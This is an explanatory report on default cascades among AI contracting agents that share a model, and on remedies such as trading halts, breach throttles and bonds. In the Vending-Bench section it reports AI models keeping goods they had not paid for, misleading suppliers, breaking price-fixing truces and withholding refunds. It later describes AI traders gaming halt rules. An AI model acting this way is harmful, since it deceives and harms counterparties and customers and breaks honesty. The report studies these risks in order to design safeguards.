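# Circuit breakers, breach throttles and reputation bonds for AI contracting agents

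## How AI agents could break many contracts at once, and four proposed remedies

An AI contracting agent is an AI system that negotiates, accepts, performs or ends contracts on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Most of these agents run on large language models, and a few companies make the models most of them use, so the agents of unrelated firms may well share a model. If those agents also react similarly to bad news, one shock could lead many of them to break their contracts within the same hour, and the firms on the other side might then be unable to keep their own promises. This chain, in which one party's default (a failure to pay or deliver when due) leaves others unable to meet their obligations, is called a default cascade.

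Four measures might dampen such a cascade: pauses like those on stock exchanges, limits on how fast agents may leave their contracts, money posted in advance, and the loss of a good reputation. Each has some track record in finance, in bankruptcy law, on blockchains or in experiments with AI agents. Nobody has documented a large default cascade among AI contracting agents, so most of the evidence on these measures is analogy. The direct evidence comes from small trials and simulations.

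### What contracting agents do now

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents made deals for people. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 employees an agent and a $100 budget each. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without asking anyone for approval, which Anthropic does not recommend for real deployments. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. Every agent in that run used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

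Large firms have begun to use narrower versions of these agents. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* describes a chatbot, built by Pactum, that negotiates smaller contracts for equipment the retailer uses itself. It has negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at the same time. The chatbot reportedly only negotiates, but if a similar system also decided when to end contracts, one decision rule would apply to 2,000 firms.

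Payment records give a wider view, though they are hard to interpret. Much of the public data concerns x402, a payment protocol that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When a program asks a website for something, such as data, the server replies with a price, and the program sends back a signed authorisation to pay in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a Coinbase figure of over 160 million such payments in the year before June 2026. It also cites more than 550,000 AI agent identities registered on blockchains by October 2026.

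The sums AI agents pay are tiny. Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis, which found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, were for less than 10 cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 16,892 buyers made 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five and a half cents per payment. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) compares a year of agent payments, worth $73 million, with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes annually, a ratio of roughly 1 to 200,000.

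Many of the payments may involve neither an agent nor a trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. It classed 21% as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop, and another 64% as transfers within a cluster of linked wallets. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) covered three blockchains. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, it estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, looked like the work of AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. That estimate may be too low, because an agent that repeatedly buys the same service looks like a script.

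A default cascade requires promises with a gap between agreement and delivery, as in Project Deal and ordinary supply contracts like Walmart's. An x402 buyer pays at once from a wallet its developer has already funded, so neither side owes the other anything once the service arrives. The millions of x402 micropayments show that agents can transact in bulk without a person approving each step, but not that agents already owe each other much.

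### Breach as a choice

A breach is a failure to do what a contract requires, whether by choice or inability. In common-law systems, the party in breach usually has to pay the other side enough to leave it as well off as if the contract had been performed. If a seller promised a good at 100 and the buyer has to pay 130 for it elsewhere, the seller owes 30. Courts order a party to perform only in limited cases, such as when the good is unique.

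This remedy leaves room for efficient breach, in which the breaching party is better off even after fully compensating the other side. Suppose a seller has promised a machine for 100 to a buyer who values it at 120, and a third firm offers 150. The seller can take the 150, pay the first buyer 20 for the lost bargain, and keep 130 instead of 100. The first buyer is no worse off, and the machine goes to the firm that values it most. This argument depends on full compensation, but in practice lawsuits cost money, some losses are hard to prove, and payment can come long after the harm.

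Seen this way, a contract gives each party an option to perform or pay damages, and an agent told only to maximise profit has reason to compare the two costs and choose the lower. Human managers make the same comparison, but many also care about a long relationship or dread a dispute. An agent considers these things only if its training or instructions lead it to.

Simulations suggest that models told only to maximize profit can become careless about what they owe. In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, with the sole aim of earning as much as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. In separate runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven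 AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. The truces were price-fixing deals that no court would enforce, and a simulated supplier cannot sue, so these runs are weak evidence about agents that face a real legal penalty.

It is unclear how real that penalty is. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that courts offer no recourse against an AI agent, which has no legal status and risks little beyond being shut down. The injured party can still sue the agent's principal if it can find them. That may be difficult on public payment networks. Hodge notes that although agent registries let people declare which agents they own, doing so is voluntary and most participants do not.

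### A thousand sellers on one model

In a worked example, a thousand AI agents, all running on the same model, have each sold one unit of a good for delivery next month at a price of 100. Before the delivery date, the market price rises to *S*. A seller that delivers receives 100 but must either buy a unit at *S* or give up one it could have sold for *S*, so delivering costs it *S* − 100. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer loses the same amount, because it must pay *S* for a unit it had agreed to buy for 100.

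If every seller in breach had to pay that loss in full, breach would gain it nothing. But some buyers will not sue, some sellers will be impossible to trace, and some disputes will settle for less. Suppose that a breaching seller expects to pay two thirds of the buyer's loss. Then

gain from breach = (*S* − 100) − ⅔(*S* − 100) = (*S* − 100)/3.

| Market price *S* | Cost of performing | Expected payment after breach | Seller's gain from breach |
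|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 130 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 160 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

At a price of 130, each seller gains 10 by breaching. All thousand agents compare the same numbers in the same way, so they all breach together. This is correlated breach, in which many agents breach at about the same time because they share a model, information or a decision rule. It is not efficient breach, since the sellers' total gain of 10,000 equals the buyers' expected loss.

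The shared rule matters because it can turn a gradual rise in breaches into a sudden one. Suppose breaching also carries a fixed cost, such as the trouble of a dispute. If that cost varies evenly between 0 and 10 across the thousand sellers, about 467 of them breach at a price of 114 and about 533 at 116. If the cost is 5 for every seller, none breaches at 114 and all thousand do at 116. The average cost is the same in both cases, but in the second a buyer or regulator watching the market would have had no warning.

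Suppose each buyer owes the same good to its own customer, also at 100. The breaches do not make the good scarcer, because the buyers now need the thousand units that the sellers no longer need. But they shift the burden of finding money at short notice from the sellers to the buyers. Each buyer needs an extra 30 today to buy a replacement at 130. It can expect to recover 20 from the seller, perhaps months later, and loses the other 10.

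What happens next depends on the buyer's cash reserves. A buyer with 30 or more delivers to its customer and ends up 10 poorer. A buyer with less than 10 is ruined by the loss, no matter when compensation arrives. A buyer with between 10 and 30 could bear the loss but cannot find the cash today, so it defaults, even though compensation would have saved it had it come in time. Several of the proposed remedies mainly help this middle group.

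Suppose that 300 of the thousand buyers have less than 30 and cannot borrow. They default, and their 300 customers go without the good. If those customers also owe the good to others, and the same share of them are short of cash, 90 more defaults follow, then 27, and so on. The cascade stops after about 430 defaults beyond the first thousand breaches, because each default causes only 0.3 more on average. If each firm supplied four others instead of one, each default would cause 1.2 more, and the cascade would grow until no firms were left to reach.

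So far, the later defaults happen because buyers are unable to perform. If the buyers' agents run on the same model as the sellers', buyers with ample cash breach too, because a replacement costs 30 and breaching costs an expected 20. All thousand customers then go unserved. Each buyer collects 20 from its seller, pays 20 to the next party in the chain, and breaks even, while the party at the end bears the loss of 10.

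### The shared rule and the chain of contracts

The example contains two causes of a cascade, a shared decision rule and contagion along chains of contracts, and either can operate alone. If the thousand buyers were households that owed the good to nobody, the shared rule would still produce a thousand breaches at once, but no second round. If the sellers all decided differently and a single large one went bankrupt, its customers could still fail and cause others to fail.

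*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than those of humans. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among its risks a synchronised run or withdrawal, in which many agents independently respond to the same signal at the same time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives some evidence of correlated failure. Two agents on the same model failed together in 90% of the missions in which either failed, although the paper's "contracts" are specifications of software behaviour, not legal agreements.

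A shared rule also defeats a careful buyer's usual defence of spreading orders among sellers. Suppose a buyer splits an order among ten sellers, each with a one in ten chance of breaching. The chance that all ten breach is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they follow the same rule on the same information.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make this point more generally in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though the views are their own. They model a fleet of agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and show that sharing it creates a minimum risk of extreme harm that stays the same however many agents join the fleet. Contagion depends instead on the network of links between agents and spreads widely only past a threshold, much as the chain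 above grows once a default causes more than one other. Agents may also copy one another, which the example of the thousand sellers leaves out. If they copy more under stress, the fleet can start to act in unison even without a common shock. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee name calibration to real deployments as the main open problem.

Contagion has the longer history. *Network and Risk Analysis of Surety Bonds* (2025) describes how many construction contractors with strong credit failed after an oil embargo, and how trouble at a minor subcontractor can spread through a whole project. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines an AI version set in 2028. A bug at one internet provider sends agents looking for servers elsewhere, other agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, and power cuts and market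 chaos follow. The story is fiction, but it is a fair objection to blaming the shared model alone, because its agents are of many different kinds and each does what its owner built it to do.

### Four measures and what each acts on

Nagaraj and Lee favour limiting dependence on any single model before trouble starts. The four measures here are less drastic. They leave the shared model in place and are meant to change when its agents breach contracts, how many breach at once, or whether breaching is profitable.

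A circuit breaker, or halt, is a rule that pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. (In AI safety, the term also names a different technique, which stops a model from producing harmful output.) A platform that hosts the thousand contracts might suspend all terminations for a day once fifty sellers have breached within an hour. The pause interrupts the shared rule but does not change its result, so if the price is still 130 the next morning, a seller still gains 10 by breaching. A halt therefore helps most when the price change was a brief spike or a data error. It can also slow contagion by giving a solvent buyer that is short of cash a day to borrow, but only if the buyer's own deadline is extended too. A stay, imposed by law, or a standstill, agreed among the parties, can extend that deadline by temporarily barring people from ending contracts or collecting debts.

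In Nagaraj and Lee's continuous-time model, if a harm is irreversible and strikes too suddenly to intercept, monitoring the agents or intervening while they run, including by halting them, does not change the chance that it eventually happens. A late delivery is not such a harm because money can mostly repair it, though a buyer's bankruptcy may be closer to one.

A breach throttle limits how many contracts an agent or group of agents may breach, end or renegotiate in a given time. With a limit of fifty a day, the thousand breaches would take twenty days, giving the last buyers affected almost three weeks to find other supplies. Like a halt, a throttle delays breaches without changing the shared rule that leads to them. It also limits contagion by reducing the number of breaches that could trigger others at any one time. However, each agent in the example has only one contract, so a limit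 per agent would have no effect. The limit has to cover all the agents on the same model, and someone has to identify them. A seller can also breach by doing nothing. Software can block a notice of termination, but it cannot ensure delivery unless the platform already controls the goods or the money.

The third measure is the bond, or stake, which is money or other assets that a party posts in advance and forfeits on breach. In the automatic version, called slashing, code takes part or all of the stake when its owner breaks a rule. A bond acts directly on the shared rule because it changes every agent's calculation. At a price of 130, a forfeit of more than 10 on top of the expected damages makes performing cheaper than breaching, but at 160 a forfeit just over 10 would be too small. Whether a bond also stops contagion depends on who receives the forfeited money. If it goes to the injured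 buyer at once, it covers part of the 30 that the buyer needs that day, but if it goes into a common fund or the code destroys it, the buyer is as short of cash as before.

A reputation bond is a valuable track record, sometimes backed by a deposit, that an agent loses if it breaches. Xu proposes that agents without assets should stake their record of past work as collateral. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, once a breach is verified, each counterparty should limit its dealings with the offending agent in proportion to the breach, and restore them after the agent has made it good. This threat can deter a breach if future business is worth more than the 10 at stake and the agent cannot simply return under a new name. It does little to stop contagion, because a seller's lost reputation gives the buyer no cash. It may also be weakest when many agents breach at once. Buyers can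 easily shun one seller that breached when 999 others performed, but if all thousand breached on the same afternoon, buyers may have no seller with a clean record to turn to.

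## Trading halts on stock exchanges

US stock exchanges have had rules for halting trading in a falling market since 1988, so these halts have a much longer record than anything designed for AI agents. But a trading halt mainly stops people from making new deals, while a halt on breaches would interfere with existing promises that fall due on a fixed date.

### How the US rules took shape

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that parts of the market had in effect shut down in the chaos, and that planned halts would be far better. The exchanges adopted their first market-wide rule a year later. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from six trading and investment firms, describes how they then struggled to find the right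 threshold for a halt.

The 1988 rule closed the market for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls equalled 12% and 19% at the time, but became smaller percentages as the index rose. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but on 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall, only 4.54%, still stopped trading for 30 minutes. When the market reopened, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and trading ended for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, noted that the Dow had fallen as far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945. Many observers thought the second threshold had added to the selling because it was so near and reaching it would close the market until the next morning.

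The exchanges then chose 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes, just short of the first threshold, and rebounded within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) did pause trading in an S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds that afternoon, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The timing suggests that even a very short pause can help when computers are selling to one another, though one case cannot prove it.

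The present rule dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

A central data system calculates the three levels each morning and checks the index every second after the market opens. If the index crosses a level, the system alerts the exchanges, and each exchange halts the stocks listed on it. Traders can still place or cancel many orders, but new orders wait in a queue. After 15 minutes, each exchange holds an auction that matches each stock's waiting orders at a single price, and then normal trading resumes.

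A separate rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks, some of which traded for a penny during the flash crash. For most large stocks, it forbids trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the lowest asking price drops to the lower limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The same happens if the highest bid rises to the upper limit and stays there for 15 seconds. An auction then restarts trading.

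On 24 August 2015 this rule triggered almost 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, although the S&P 500 never fell 7%. Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single stock. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other. With some shares not trading and others paused, the funds were harder to price and firms could not safely make these trades. Several funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

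### March 2020

The market-wide rule of 2012 had its first real test in March 2020, after Covid-19 reached the United States and Europe. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days that month.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

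On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had begun trading. Some linked markets were slower to stop. CME staff heard about each halt on a conference call and then halted futures by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during those delays.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier after each reopening, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But the exchanges were evaluating their own rule, and volatility often fades after a burst of selling even without a halt.

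*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* offers a better test because it uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. The halts made prices more volatile just after reopening and widened the bid-ask spread, the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade group, also published a favourable study, announced in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The study found that selling pressure eased after the halts, but Investment Executive reported that it also found wider spreads. The halts seem to have brought in buyers but raised the cost of trading for a while.

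The United States has come close to another market-wide halt at least twice since then. The S&P 500 fell about 5.9% on 11 June 2020 and about 6% on 4 April 2025 after President Trump announced new tariffs. According to Troise and Veiga (2026), in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, a sharp fall in AI stocks took the index down 3.7% in a day in November 2026. That is only about half the fall needed for a halt.

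### China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

China's rule lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index crossed both levels in one afternoon. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

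The two thresholds were so close that the first halt served as a warning that the second was coming, and anyone who wanted to sell that day had a few minutes to do it. The US exchanges had the same problem in 1997. Today, the market must fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, and seven more to close for the day.

South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main share index, the KOSPI, falls 8%. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) describes a halt on 6 November 2026 as the tenth of the year. Going by the figures in Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), there were only six from 2000 to the end of 2025.

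The KOSPI rose the next day after nine of the first twelve halts, including a 9.6% jump in March 2026, but the pattern then weakened. On 7 July the index closed down 4.9% despite a halt, and it lost another 5.4% the next trading day. Brokers blamed margin calls, which require investors who bought with borrowed money to put in more cash, and funds that use borrowing to magnify daily price moves. A fund that has to sell after a fall still has to sell when the halt ends 20 minutes later. The thousand sellers on one model would be in a similar position if the price were still 130 when their halt ended.

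Korea also has a narrower device, the sidecar, which stops only automated "program" trading. It takes effect when KOSPI 200 futures move at least 5% and stay there for a minute (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Program orders in the same direction then stop for five minutes, while individual investors carry on trading. This is the closest stock market equivalent to a rule that pauses AI agents but leaves people free to act.

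The sidecar's record is not encouraging. By September 2026 the exchange had used it 49 times that year on the KOSPI, compared with 26 times in all of 2008 (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). On two days in late July, prices kept falling after the sidecar until a full halt. Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five minutes and then arrive all at once. Defenders replied that an overheated market was bound to fall, which is fair, since a pause cannot make an overpriced stock worth its price. The United States scrapped its own sidecar in 1999. Hong Kong lets trading in a fast-moving stock continue for five minutes, but only within a price band.

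### Why a halt might help or backfire

The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made the main theoretical case for halts in 1991. In a crash, an investor who thinks shares are cheap may still not buy, because prices move so fast that nobody can tell what price an order will get. When these investors stay away, prices fall further and the uncertainty grows. A halt lets them see how many people want to sell, decide what they would pay and place orders before trading resumes. On this view, a halt works by bringing in buyers, which fits the March 2020 evidence fairly well.

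Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave the classic objection to trading halts in 1994. If traders fear that the market will close before they can sell, they sell earlier. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes a halt more likely, which is known as the magnet effect. A halt rule can therefore cause some of the volatility it was meant to prevent, including on days when the price would not otherwise have reached the threshold.

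In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reach a similar result by a different argument. Their model has two investors who disagree about how the economy will grow. The more optimistic one borrows to buy extra shares, which is safe enough while she can sell at any moment. She cannot sell during a halt, so she has to cut her borrowing beforehand by selling shares to the pessimist, who will buy them only at a lower price. Even without panic, volatility therefore rises as the price nears the threshold, and so does the chance of crossing it.

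According to Kim's (2025) summary of the paper, halts usually leave investors worse off overall, but can leave them better off when many are irrational speculators. The four economists also found their model's main predicted patterns in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020.

The MWCB Working Group disagreed that the US thresholds attract prices. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but did not reach the 7% threshold. On the four halt days it fell well past 7% after trading resumed but never reached the next threshold, 13%, even when it came within a percentage point. The group reasoned that if the thresholds attracted prices, prices should have settled near one or gone on to the next.

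This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices approach a threshold, and where prices go after reaching it reveals little about their speed beforehand. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to rush to trade before the halt. 18 March was the only day on which prices approached the threshold gradually during trading. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, which the market has not reached since the present rule began.

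China's experience is better evidence for a magnet effect, but it too comes from only two days in a market that was already falling. The length of the halts may explain much of the difference between the two countries. Traders can sell again 15 minutes after the first US halt, while those in China had to wait until the next day after the second halt. Investors in money market funds had a similar reason to hurry when a fund might soon restrict withdrawals.

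### Brunnermeier on halts for AI traders

All of this evidence comes from markets in which people could usually work out, eventually, what the other side was doing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) examines what happens if they cannot. Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, wrote the paper for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole. He calls the problem asymmetric understanding. AI agents have learned from so much human writing that they can predict how people will respond, but people cannot reliably predict what the agents will do.

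In his account, halts have worked because they give people time to regain a shared understanding of the market. They also give slower traders time to enter the market and buy some of what others are selling. Both benefits depend on people being able to find out why prices moved. A trader who cannot explain a fall has good reason not to buy, since the price may fall further for the same unknown reason. If AI systems caused the fall, 15 minutes may not be long enough to understand it.

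AI traders could also exploit the halt rule itself. They could sell before the price reaches the threshold, which would strengthen the magnet effect. They could also trigger a halt deliberately to keep rivals from trading, or take positions to profit from the reopening auction.

An off switch for AI trading would be more drastic than a trading halt, and Brunnermeier thinks it may be an illusion. Algorithms do most of the buying and selling that lets others trade easily, so switching them off in a crisis would remove the market's main buyers. It would also cut off hedges, the offsetting trades that protect firms from losses, and set off margin calls. People could not replace the algorithms at short notice. Traders will know that a regulator aware of these risks may never dare to use the switch.

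He proposes dividing the market in advance. One venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, the regulator could switch it off and temporarily let essential trading move to the slow one. Splitting buyers and sellers between two venues would make markets less efficient in normal times, but the slow venue would keep people in practice. Without that practice, he argues, the fallback would decay, much as people who rely on satellite navigation lose the ability to find their own way.

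Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person to approve large trades. If the size limit is too high, the AI acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve everything without looking. Even a careful person may not understand the trade, in which case approval provides someone to hold legally liable but does not restore control.

Brunnermeier describes these ideas as speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist who discussed the paper at the meeting, was more sceptical of the scenario. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asked whether AI might stay calm and keep buying when people panic. He also suggested that the greatest danger may be AI systems acting alike, as happened in 1987 with portfolio insurance, a strategy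 that led many investors to sell as prices fell. According to The Next Web (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England gave a similar warning in June 2026.

To illustrate how likely AI systems are to act alike, Rajan asked three companies' chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. This gives some hope that agents built on different models will not all react alike, but it is not evidence about how a thousand agents on the same model would react. Researchers have begun to test both similar behaviour and trading pauses in simulated markets.

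Not all of Brunnermeier's worries apply to contracts. A decision to breach is often easy to explain. In the earlier example, breaching costs a seller 20 and performing costs 30, so a manager can understand the decision as easily as the agent can, and may agree with it. Human approval would instead help because managers differ in how fast they answer, how much they value a customer and how much they fear a dispute. Among a thousand managers, some would refuse, and the rest would not all act within the same hour.

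His point about a fallback applies more directly. A platform can safely switch off the agents that manage a firm's contracts only if someone at the firm knows what it has promised and can keep delivering it. Otherwise, switching off the agents to stop a wave of deliberate breaches would cause widespread accidental ones.

### What to measure and what to pause

Exchanges can base trading halts on a stock index, a single public number that changes every second and is hard to fake, but contracts have no equivalent. The best signal for a contracting platform is probably the number of notices that end a contract or demand new terms, especially if the platform counts them separately for each underlying model. These notices come earlier than missed deliveries, which appear only once the damage has begun. The price of the goods is a less reliable signal because a price rise is harmless if sellers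 honor their contracts.

The threshold should be a share of live contracts rather than a fixed number, for the same reason that US exchanges stopped using fixed point drops. Fifty notices an hour amount to 5% of a thousand contracts but only 0.5% of ten thousand. The threshold should also give more weight to larger contracts. Otherwise someone could sign many tiny contracts between accounts they control, break them all, and freeze everyone else's business. Similarly, the MWCB Working Group preferred a broad index partly because a burst of orders can distort the price of a single security. There could also be several thresholds of rising severity, and Google DeepMind has proposed tiered halts for markets of AI agents.

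Speed is a harder problem, because a thousand agents running on one model could all send notices in the same second, before any counter reaches fifty. The platform would therefore have to hold each notice for a few minutes before it took legal effect, and could suspend them all if too many arrived in that time.

The halt should stop notices of termination and demands for new terms, but not deliveries and payments, because stopping those would prevent willing firms from keeping their promises. The platform could also copy Hong Kong by letting the parties renegotiate during the pause, but only within a narrow range of prices. If firms make contracts through several platforms, those platforms would need to halt together, or agents would send their notices through whichever one was still open. Even in March 2020, futures trading continued for a minute after the stock market stopped.

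Contracts could also have a magnet effect. Suppose the price is 112 today and is equally likely to be 130 or 94 tomorrow, when delivery is due. As before, a seller that breaches expects to pay two thirds of the buyer's loss, so breaching today costs 8. A seller that waits will breach at a cost of 20 if the price rises to 130, or deliver and gain 6 if it falls to 94. Waiting costs 7 on average, so every seller waits.

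Now add a halt that can trap sellers. If it comes into force tomorrow, a trapped seller has to deliver at a cost of 30 instead of breaching for 20. Let *p* be the chance that a seller is trapped if the price rises. Then

expected cost of waiting = ½[20(1 − *p*) + 30*p*] − ½(6) = 7 + 5*p*.

Once *p* exceeds 20%, waiting costs more than the 8 it costs to breach today. If the platform lets fifty of the thousand sellers out before it halts the rest, *p* is 95% and waiting costs 11.75. All thousand agents make this calculation and try to breach today, though none would have breached at today's price without the halt. The halt still limits the damage, since only fifty get out. But in half of all cases the price would have dropped to 94, and every seller would have preferred to deliver.

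Sellers rush because the halt outlasts their deadline and so takes away their choice to breach. If the platform extended the deadline by the length of the halt, sellers could still decide whether to breach after the halt ended, and would have much less reason to hurry.

### Deadlines during a halt

The buyers need the extra time even more than the sellers do. Suppose a platform halts everything, including deliveries and payments, from noon on Tuesday to noon on Wednesday, but leaves every deadline in place. If 400 of the thousand buyers owe their own customers a delivery by 5 p.m. on Tuesday, all 400 default, including those with plenty of cash and goods. If each default causes 0.3 more on average, as in the earlier example, the total is about 570 defaults. Without a halt, the breaches in that example led to about 430.

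Leaving deliveries and payments open avoids this result but does not help a buyer whose seller breached just before the halt. That buyer still needs 30 by 5 p.m. for a replacement, and if it has only 15 in cash, it must borrow the rest. Moving its deadline to 5 p.m. on Wednesday gives it a day to find a lender. Greenwald and Stein's argument about buyers in a crash also applies to lenders, who need time to see which firms are sound.

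The extension has to cover every contract in the chain. If the buyer may deliver a day late but its customer has a contract elsewhere that still falls due on Tuesday, the customer defaults instead. Many contracts also contain cross-default clauses, which treat a default on one debt as a default on others, so one missed deadline outside the platform can cause defaults inside it. Code that seizes a deposit at 5 p.m. will also do so during the halt unless its developer built in an exception for halts from the start.

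Stock exchanges can mostly ignore this problem because their halts are short, and a 15-minute pause rarely affects whether anyone can pay a debt that day. But the London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as war approached, and stayed shut for months. Many London firms had guaranteed bills of exchange, which are written promises to pay on a set date, and relied on foreign clients to send the money, which stopped arriving. Within days the government postponed payment of the bills by a month, because otherwise firms that were sound in peacetime would have failed on the due date.

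Such a postponement can also harm creditors. A firm that expected to receive 100 on Tuesday may be unable to pay wages that evening if its debtor gets an extension. A platform could exempt small payments and perishable goods from the halt, and charge interest on the rest. It could also limit the halt to a day or less, since giving debtors more time makes creditors wait longer for their money.

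## Simulated markets of AI traders: how alike they act and whether a pause helps

The example of the thousand sellers assumed that agents running on the same model make the same choice when they see the same price. Researchers have begun letting language models trade in simulated markets to test how alike AI agents are. One team also compared an exchange-style trading pause with limits on the agents themselves.

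### How alike the models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from four companies the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. In each scenario, the model decided how much to buy or sell.

Some agreement between traders is harmless. If a share is worth 120 and trades at 100, every sensible trader buys it. The researchers used a linear fit to remove the part of each model's decisions explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what remained, the residual, across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more closely their residuals moved together. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies once capability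 was accounted for.

A short formula shows why this matters for a large group of agents. Suppose *N* agents each have a residual with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. Then

variance of the group's average residual = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first part shrinks as the group grows, because the agents' separate quirks cancel out, while the second part is a floor that stays the same at any group size. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an average correlation of just under 0.5. By the formula, combining eight such models cuts the variance to about 0.011, compared with less than 0.003 for eight independent models.

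The same arithmetic applies to breaches. Suppose each of a thousand sellers has a 10% chance of breaching on a given day, so a hundred breach on average. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is about 9, and the number almost always falls between 70 and 130. If any two decisions have a correlation of 0.48, the standard deviation is about 208. With an average of a hundred, a spread that wide means most days bring few breaches and some bring many hundreds.

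The measured floor could be too low for this purpose, because it comes from seven different models and a thousand copies of one model would presumably be more alike. It could also be too high, because the residuals include sensible reactions to trends and analysts, so some of the correlation may be shared good judgement. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence of a link with capability than 21 independent pairs would be, because they reuse the same seven models. The most capable model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also well behind the best current ones.

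If the result holds, spreading agents across several companies' models would help less than one might hope, because about half the variance in these data would remain even with perfect mixing. Rajan's three chatbots wrote three different verses, but a trading decision has far fewer good answers than a request for a verse.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

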